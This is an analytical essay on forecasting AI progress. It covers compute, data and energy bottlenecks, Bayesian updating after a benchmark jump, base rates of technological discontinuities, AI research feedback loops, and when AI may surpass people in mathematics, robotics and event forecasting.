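The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths up to 2030. Progress could slow because of limits on data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates its own development. Which path to expect depends partly on which input drove past gains and how long that input can keep growing.

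Growth in compute requires money, chips and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would grow by 37% a year. A share of 5% today would reach 100% in about nine and a half years.

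Money could run out sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and three more years of fourfold annual growth would bring its spending to about $2.5 trillion a year. Electricity is also a limit. If capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 116-fold in four years. Even if chips became ten times as efficient in that time, running them would take almost 12 times as much power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) already expected growth in training compute to slow.

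*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives rates for other inputs, so we can estimate how such a slowdown would affect progress. It puts improvements in training algorithms at about threefold a year and improvements after pretraining at another threefold. The second figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic. On a log scale, compute supplies 41% of the combined growth, so if training compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, progress would continue at 59% of its old pace. But some algorithmic gains depend on scale. If algorithms improved only as fast as Forethought's figures imply for fixed compute, the pace would fall to about 46%, and a threshold that had been five years away would take about 11 years to reach.

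If data is the limit, the forecast depends on when developers will need more text than exists. If they keep the same ratio of text to model size, the text needed for a run grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.1-fold a year. At Chinchilla's ratio, one of today's largest runs would need 41 trillion tokens, and the largest runs would need all of the internet's estimated 200 to 500 trillion in two to three years. At the much higher ratio that developers use to get small, cheap models, runs would need even the upper estimate in about a year. Training on the same text four times would delay the shortage by nearly two years. After that, further growth would have to come from new kinds of data or from synthetic text, which takes compute to generate.

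*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists good data as a possible bottleneck, but cites an argument that most algorithmic progress works by getting more out of each example. If so, a shortage of good data would matter less.

If a jump came from experience, further progress requires a continuing supply of harder tasks that can be scored reliably, and enough compute to practise on them. Each further gain from reinforcement learning takes more practice than the last. Once reinforcement learning uses its full share of a company's compute, a tenfold increase in practice takes about a year and a half if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Where practice requires a laboratory or a physical machine, it also takes time that more compute cannot remove.

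Progress in methods depends on research effort, and its rate varies widely between fields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. The compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard halved every 16 months, and for Go programs it halved every four. Among algorithms more generally, close to half of the classes studied barely improved on very large datasets over several decades. The language-model rate is therefore not a safe assumption for a new field.

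Steady improvement in methods also tends to require more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in the human research workforce to slow, so AI assistance would have to make up the difference.

If the test itself caused the jump, the earlier trend is still the best forecast, preferably measured with a better test.

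### One jump, three forecasts

A hypothetical example shows how much the explanation matters. The best score on some measure has been rising by 10 points a year and should reach 100 in January 2027. Instead, a new system scores 130 that month, three years ahead of trend. We want to know when the score will reach 190. Without the jump, it would have done so in January 2036.

If the developer made a one-time increase in scale and the old rate then resumes, the remaining 60 points take six years.

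The developer may instead have borrowed the gain from the future by spending several years of budget growth at once. Suppose progress then halves to 5 points a year until the old trend line catches up. The two lines meet at 160 points in January 2033, and the old rate resumes. The score reaches 190 in January 2036, as it would have without the jump. A borrowed gain therefore brings forward only the thresholds below the point where the lines meet.

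If the slope changes to 20 points a year at the jump and stays there, the remaining 60 points would take only three years. At 16 points a year, which is closer to the best fits for Anthropic, they would take three years and nine months.

| Explanation | Predicted score, January 2028 | Score reaches 190 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time scale-up | 140 | January 2033 |
| Borrowed gain | 135 | January 2036 |
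| Lasting slope change | 150 | January 2030 |

Ships and superconductors are real examples of the last two. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that nobody built a ship larger by many measures than the steamship Great Eastern for about 40 years. In 1987, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. AI Impacts calculated that this record, by contrast, then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

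Before new results arrive, we have to base the weights on similar cases and what we know about the cause. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 technological trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Twenty of the trends had a jump of more than ten years, so 70% of the trends with jumps also had a change in rate that coincided with one. But those 20 trends had 88 jumps between them, so as few as 16% of the jumps may have come with a change in rate. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. We give the slope change and the one-time scale-up a weight of 40% each, and the borrowed gain 20%.

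### Updating on the next result

Suppose the best system scores 147 in January 2028. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's weight by how likely it made that result, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. If measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, then

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−(x − m)² / 50)

where x is the measured score, m is the score that the explanation predicted, and 50 is twice the square of the standard deviation. The slope change predicted 150, so its likelihood factor is e^(−9/50), or 0.835, and its product is 0.4 × 0.835 = 0.334. The products for the scale-up and the borrowed gain are 0.150 and 0.011. Dividing each by their total, 0.495, gives the new weights.

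| Explanation | Weight before | After a score of 147 | After a score of 138 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time scale-up | 40% | 30% | 66% |
| Borrowed gain | 20% | 2% | 30% |
| Lasting slope change | 40% | 67% | 4% |

Only the slope change reaches 190 before 2032, so the new result moves the chance of crossing by then from 40% to either 67% or 4%. These probabilities are more useful than the average crossing date, which was around May 2032 before the new result, because none of the three explanations predicts a crossing in that year.

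Evidence about the cause changes the forecast by changing the starting weights. If the developer had disclosed that the new system used the old method with far more compute, we might have started with 50% for the scale-up, 40% for the borrowed gain and 10% for the slope change. The same score of 147 would then raise the weight on the slope change to only 28%.

The calculation treats the 130 as exact. If the first score had the same error as the second, a score of 147 would raise the slope change from 40% to 56% instead of 67%.

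Waiting helps more than it looks from these percentages, because the predictions diverge over time. A score exactly on the steeper line would multiply the odds of a slope change over a one-time scale-up by only 1.6 after six months, but by 7.4 after one year and about 3,000 after two. The steep part of OpenAI's loss curve covers only nine months, so it is still easy to misread.

### The base rate of large jumps

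In AI Impacts' survey, 32% of the trends contained a robust jump of at least 100 years ahead of trend, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The group chose trends that looked abrupt, so 32% is an upper limit for technologies in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. If a third of those 12 passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate would be 8%.

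The 32% covers a trend's whole recorded history, which sometimes spans thousands of years. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade. Counting by results instead of years gives a much higher figure, since 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. At that rate, a benchmark with ten new records a year would have a 13% chance of such a jump each year. Neither figure is easy to apply to other trends, because those with frequent records usually advance in smaller steps. Anyone who follows many benchmarks is also more likely to see a jump in at least one, so the forecaster should choose the measure in advance.

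There are good reasons to doubt that the survey applies to AI. None of the eight cases was close to 100 years ahead of trend. Only the later versions of AlphaGo were more than ten years ahead, and that figure depends on a doubtful conversion. The image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Grace also found that jumps were more common in secondary features, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. Companies compete hard to raise AI capabilities, and by Christiano's argument about Go, this should leave fewer easy gains.

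A sudden increase in investment can also cause a jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Anthropic alone now spends more than that on compute in a year, so an equally abrupt increase is much harder to imagine for AI.

The best reason to use the survey is that it shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Early aircraft improved gradually, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly the whole distance. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have expected this jump. An AI system whose reliability rises smoothly could become useful just as abruptly once it can finish a whole job, and the same forecasting approach should work for AI.

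AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that progress in advanced AI is especially likely to jump. It finds none convincing enough to raise the probability above the low base rate, but treats the question as open. One argument is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop. AI Impacts replies that such loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate, but says a quantitative model predicting very fast growth could change its mind. Forecasters now have such models and, since November 2026, much more data to put into them.

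### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its forecasts had been moving fairly slowly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

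In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to imply that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

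They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
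| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method is a slope-change forecast, which assumes the faster rate continues without speeding up further. The full model lets automation speed up progress further. The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods depend on the same assessment or on related reports from Anthropic.

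The update also has a problem under Bayes' rule. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold by November 2026. Just to raise a 4% chance to 50%, the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its public estimates varied widely with the method of analysis. It is hard to see how evidence like that could favor the speed-up so strongly.

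Lifland and colleagues can reply that the 4% was never a good starting point because the old model was wrong. They do think it was wrong, but they looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. This makes the February 2027 date hard to rely on, because the method behind it keeps the old model's assumptions and selects runs that were very unlikely under them.

It is also uncertain whether the faster rate will last. Mowshowitz emphasises METR's finding that neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns seemed likely to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

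### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions. One is how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and the other is whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. A higher ECI score gives a company more research labour, because its AI can do more of the work.
2. More labour increases total research effort, to the extent that shortages of compute for experiments allow.
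3. More research effort raises the ECI score further.

If AI labour caused the faster progress, the first stage of the loop is stronger than Davidson had thought. Otherwise, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so the third stage is stronger. Even a sceptic who denies that AI helped much therefore has a reason to expect a stronger loop.

Davidson first wrote, on 12 November, that anyone who accepted the faster progress had to raise their estimate of at least one stage, but added in a revision on 18 November that this does not follow if other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, also grew much faster. Tadepalli later argued that research compute at Anthropic probably did. If so, the faster progress is weaker evidence about the loop, at least to the extent that Anthropic would have bought the compute without AI.

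Davidson thinks the evidence makes an accelerating loop moderately more likely, but says "it could still go either way". The second stage is the main uncertainty. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that more labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. But this does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace.

Cunningham and colleagues express the same kind of loop as a condition for acceleration that continues with the human workforce and compute held fixed:

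s + p × q > 1

The variables s, p and q are all percentage changes. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, s is the direct change in the rate of new improvements and q is the change in AI capability. When capability rises by 1%, p is the change in the rate of new improvements. In an invented example with s = 0.4, p = 1.5 and q = 0.3, the total s + pq is 0.85, so growth gradually slows. If better models became more useful for research and p rose to 2.5, the total would be 1.15 and growth would keep accelerating. Because p and q are multiplied, a small value of either can keep the total low even when the other is large.

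Using the data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, though it seemed to be rising. Compounded over 15 points, a 9% gain per point raises productivity 3.6-fold, while a 15% gain raises it eightfold.

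Anthropic's staff polls allow a rough check with newer figures. The speed-up staff reported tripled between April and October, while Anthropic's version of the index was rising by about 14.5 points every six months. If the two polls are comparable, each point raised productivity by about 8%, well below the threshold. On these figures, progress could remain much faster than before 2025, but it would eventually slow if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. This conflicts with the more explosive forecasts and is compatible with Davidson's.

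### Institutions and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

If institutions need eight years to adopt a system after it scores 190, the worked forecast's three dates for widespread use are 2038, 2041 and 2044. The slope change still gives the earliest date, but most of the wait until that date is for adoption. Anyone forecasting effects on society should therefore study how long adoption takes. Kapoor and colleagues argue that reforms could shorten it.

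The argument is weaker for AI research itself, since a company can use a new model in its own experiments almost immediately. Here Kapoor and colleagues object instead that most tests of self-improvement use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) raises a similar concern about METR's evidence, which comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

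When Kapoor and colleagues first tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. An AI that cannot do such work could not replace all of a company's researchers, however fast its benchmark scores rose. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If reviewers begin accepting the papers in 2027, that would support the AI Futures Project's dates more strongly than another rise in the ECI would.

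## When to expect superhuman performance in a new domain

Go programs became superhuman by practising in an exact simulator, while AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy by learning from a fixed archive. Many fields have neither an exact simulator nor a large archive. To forecast when AI will outperform people in such a field, it helps to ask what the AI could learn from and how long each example or trial would take to produce.

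### Questions to ask of a domain

Five questions cover most of what mattered in the earlier cases. Can a computer simulate attempts? Can it check the results with little effort? How many examples already exist? How much time and money does one trial take? How much can a general model do without training specific to the field? The table gives rough answers for Go and for three fields where people expected very different rates of progress.

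| | Go | Research mathematics | Robot handling of objects | Forecasting world events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempts | Exact | Exact, since a proof is text | Approximate | Past events can stand in |
| Cheap checking | Yes | Yes, if the proof is formal | Often | Yes, but only after the event |
| Existing examples | Many games | Many papers, few formal proofs | Few | Many past questions and news reports |
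| Time per trial | About a minute | Seconds to hours | Seconds to minutes, plus resetting | Weeks to months |
| Skill from general models | Not needed | Large | Some, so far mostly in simulation | Large |

The time each trial takes strongly affects how long a system needs to practice. Suppose a skill takes a million trials to learn. If each trial is a proof attempt that takes ten seconds, and 10,000 run at once, the practice takes about 17 minutes. A hundred robots that each need a minute per attempt would take about a week. Laboratory experiments that last three months each would take 250 years, even with a thousand running at once. More laboratories would help only up to a point, because the system has to see some results before it can choose better experiments. If it needs 40 rounds of three-month experiments, it will take at least ten years.

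Better sample efficiency would shorten all of these times, and so would skill that transfers from other domains. The main disagreement is over how much skill transfers.

### Experience or general pretraining?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that learning from human examples will not be enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from experience. Human text can teach a system what people already know, but it doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to act over long periods and learn from measured consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam result, instead of a person's opinion of their plans. The Decoder connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" about general methods and compute.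 Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this idea. It reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a profile on a personal website.

Pachocki instead attributes most of AI's intelligence to pretraining and says other methods put it to use. If that is right, better pretraining should improve performance in many fields at once, including some where nobody has built a practice environment.

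Both sides accept that pretraining and practice help, but they disagree about which is scarce. This changes the forecast for any field where practice is slow. Silver and Sutton's view implies that superhuman performance in such a field will require a stream of experience from that field, while Pachocki's implies that the next general model may be enough.

### Research mathematics

Mathematics is well suited to practice because a proof can be checked without an experiment. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a program such as Lean verify every step. Examples of formal proofs are scarce, however, because mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary prose.

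DeepMind's AlphaProof got around this shortage with experience. It combined language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search (Hassabis 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, so it did not need a formal checker to answer.

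In 2026 AI moved on to famous open problems. The ways of confirming these results differed:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed, so it fails if a map of that kind sends two points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.
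- In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that it came with a formal version for Lean.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

The cause of these results is much harder to identify. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's claim that pretraining was responsible. According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and further transformative abilities should appear between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the average rate since early 2024 it would take a year, and at the rate before 2026 nearly three years. Even with an exact date, a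 forecaster would not know which fields to expect the new abilities in.

We also can't use the loss figure to separate the effects of pretraining and practice, because the model that solves problems has gone through both. Maths is one of the easiest subjects to build checkable practice problems for, and progress on Epoch AI's maths index sped up when reasoning models arrived, before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. The 2026 results most likely needed both a strong base model and long practice.

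Little is public about the other inputs. A Lean version shows that a proof is correct, but not whether Lean was used in the training or the search. Outsiders also don't know how many attempts failed for each success, or how much inference compute they used. If a company ran its model on a thousand open problems and published three solutions, that would show a very different level of ability from solving three out of three.

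Mathematics has a large literature, trials that use few resources, and reliable checking, so its progress is compatible with either view. Fields that lack one of these are more useful for deciding between the two views.

### Robotics

A robot can often check whether it succeeded, for example by detecting whether a part is in its box. Getting enough practice is harder, because simulators only approximate friction, soft materials and wear, and a physical robot can't run faster than real time. Robot movements also have no equivalent of the internet's text, so developers usually pay people to operate robots by remote control or to record their own hand movements.

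*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such recordings help, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and over 15,000 test runs of the trained robots. Performance in unfamiliar settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. Once there were enough demonstrations for each room or object, adding more barely helped. Four people could collect enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks, in new rooms and with new objects.

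AlphaFold 2's design showed the same pattern. It lost more accuracy when trained on a narrow range of protein folds than when trained on a smaller random sample. A company that films a million repetitions in one warehouse may therefore have less useful data than it would expect from the total. But Lin and colleagues trained a separate system for each task, so their result doesn't show how much data a general household robot would need.

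Robots now do some factory work well under fixed conditions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If each part were an independent attempt, the robot would get through 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time.

The more surprising result came from models sold for general use. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. This favours the general view, because knowledge learned mostly from text and code helped the models control a simulated body. The result is weaker evidence about physical robots, since a simulator leaves out much of what makes them unreliable.

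Robots may therefore get their planning and much of their common sense from general models, and their dexterity and reliability from robot data. If so, they would become competent at many tasks fairly soon after the general models improve, but would reach superhuman reliability only task by task, as companies collect enough varied experience.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasts can be scored unambiguously, but only once the outcome is known. A forecast about an election six months away can't be scored until the votes are counted. Developers can partly avoid the wait by training or testing a model on events that have already happened but took place after its training text ends, as long as search results don't reveal the answers.

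The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI bots with a team of professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score relative to the professionals for each season in which the two were compared. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
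|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Anyone who had extrapolated from this series in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind. Part of the decline may have been due to chance, since the questions and competitors changed each season, but nothing in the series suggested that the gap would almost close within a year.

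The summer result is compatible with a true lead of roughly six points for either side, since the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the bots were three points ahead, it would take about five seasons of the same size to show it at the usual level of statistical significance. With three seasons a year, superhuman forecasting could arrive well over a year before this contest confirmed it.

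Other contests also put the best AI systems near the top. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded in July that AI had likely matched superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people, though he now works with a company that makes forecasting bots. AI systems finished the cup in first and second place, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

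The bots do less well in individual rankings. In Wilson's summer comparison, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilled, so a Cup victory is weaker evidence than a season-long comparison of teams. Picking good bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

Without years of practice at forecasting, the bots seem to have improved mostly by using better general models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as a leading general model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through research with prompts and tools. But when Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers after its autumn 2025 tournament, it concluded that scaffolds make the larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Better general models may therefore explain why bots improved from year to year,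 even if the scaffold determines which bot wins.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* also runs the major models on one fixed prompt, so it can test how much of the improvement in its bot tournament comes from the models themselves. If fixed-prompt scores rise as fast as tournament scores, better models explain most of the improvement. There is also some evidence that practice in the field helps. Lightning Rod (2026) reports strong results from a small model that runs on a single GPU and can be trained for particular subjects, though the company is describing its own product.

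Forecasting is the best evidence here that delayed outcomes need not hold a field back for long. General models already had much of the required skill, including searching for evidence, weighing it and using probabilities consistently.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Everyone eventually agrees on the right answer to a forecasting question, but not on the merits of a research plan or a philosophical argument. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" where this agreement is missing. Testing their claim requires deciding what would count as growing.

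Suppose AI can complete 64-hour checkable tasks and one-hour open-ended tasks, and that both figures double every four months. A year later they are 512 hours and eight hours. The difference has grown from 63 hours to 504, but the open-ended figure is still two years behind. That lag would grow only if the open-ended figure doubled more slowly than the checkable one.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that critics mistake weaker performance for slower improvement, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One benchmark compares models' grades with experts' grades on more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026,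 while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Scores on a test of "research taste", which measures how efficiently a model designs experiments, began to improve faster around the start of 2026.

Some of his evidence is weak. He notes that books with substantial AI-written text bring in about 10% of book revenue, but this measures adoption more than quality. All of his benchmarks require a scoring method, so they may leave out the work that is hardest to judge. A model could learn to predict experts' grades without being able to write an argument that experts would admire.

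METR's November update included work of that harder kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results confirm that AI is worse at such work, but one round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing.

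METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives better evidence on the rate. Follow-up studies found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with much longer or shorter time horizons. This supports Todd. METR also found that scores were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was graded by automatic tests, so success on a checkable version of a job can exaggerate how much of the real job an AI can do.

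*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the gap is growing. It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the real-work horizon also doubled about every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months, close to Todd's estimate. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would lengthen the delay over time.

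Four months is a short period, and staff may give a new model harder work as they come to trust it, which would hold the measured horizon down. The benchmark figures are uncertain too, because METR warned that its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. There is good evidence that open-ended work lags behind checkable work, probably by a year or two, but too little to say whether the lag is growing. A forecaster could reasonably add two years to the date for a checkable version of a task, while leaving wide room for a much longer delay.

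### Do time horizons mostly reflect the supply of training data?

One explanation of METR's trend is that longer tasks contain more separate problems, and that models can solve the kinds of problem they have seen in training. A model that fails 2% of subtasks succeeds half the time on tasks with 34 of them. If it fails only 1%, it succeeds half the time on tasks with 69. A time horizon that doubles every few months would therefore mean that the failure rate halves just as often. On this explanation, it halves because developers keep multiplying the amount of relevant data and practice.

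METR's own results offer some support. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every attempt were a coin toss, the model would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of tasks. GPT-5 evidently lacked particular skills or knowledge, as the data explanation predicts, rather than making random slips. However, this doesn't show that more data supplied those skills in later models.

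The explanation also predicts a slowdown. Suppose relevant practice has been growing tenfold a year and time horizons have grown in proportion, doubling every 3.6 months. If practice could grow only as fast as training compute, about 4.5-fold a year, horizons would double every 5.5 months. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, doubling would take 20 months.

That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached a working week. Cotra and Denain also found that pretraining loss is falling faster, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining has run out of useful data. However, more code or synthetic text could have caused part of that fall.

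The data explanation is more convincing about where progress happens than about when it will slow. It fits the fast progress in software, where developers can generate endless practice tasks for models, and it gives us reason not to assume that the same skills will appear in medicine or diplomacy. It is harder to reconcile with the similar trends METR found in other domains, unless suitable data grew at a similar rate in all of them.

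### What to watch for in a new domain

The best evidence for the general view would come from a field where scores rise with each new general model, even though nobody has built a practice environment or collected much new data. The simulated humanoid may be an early example, and forecasting scores on a fixed prompt would be another. The evidence would be stronger if scores rose as pretraining loss fell across models from several companies, including models with little reinforcement learning.

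If Silver and Sutton are right, scores would instead stay well below expert level through several generations of general models, then rise quickly once agents began to practise in the field and learn from real outcomes. The most convincing evidence would be a system that discovers methods its human examples don't contain and keeps improving after those examples run out, as the original AlphaGo did through self-play. Comparing two copies of one pretrained model, only one of which practises in the field, would measure the benefit of practice directly.

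If progress depends mainly on the supply of data, it should follow data collection more closely than model release dates. Robot performance would improve after companies record many new rooms and objects, and would stall when the recordings become repetitive, even if language models keep improving. An early sign of a jump would be a company paying for thousands of hours of varied recordings in a field that AI had handled badly.
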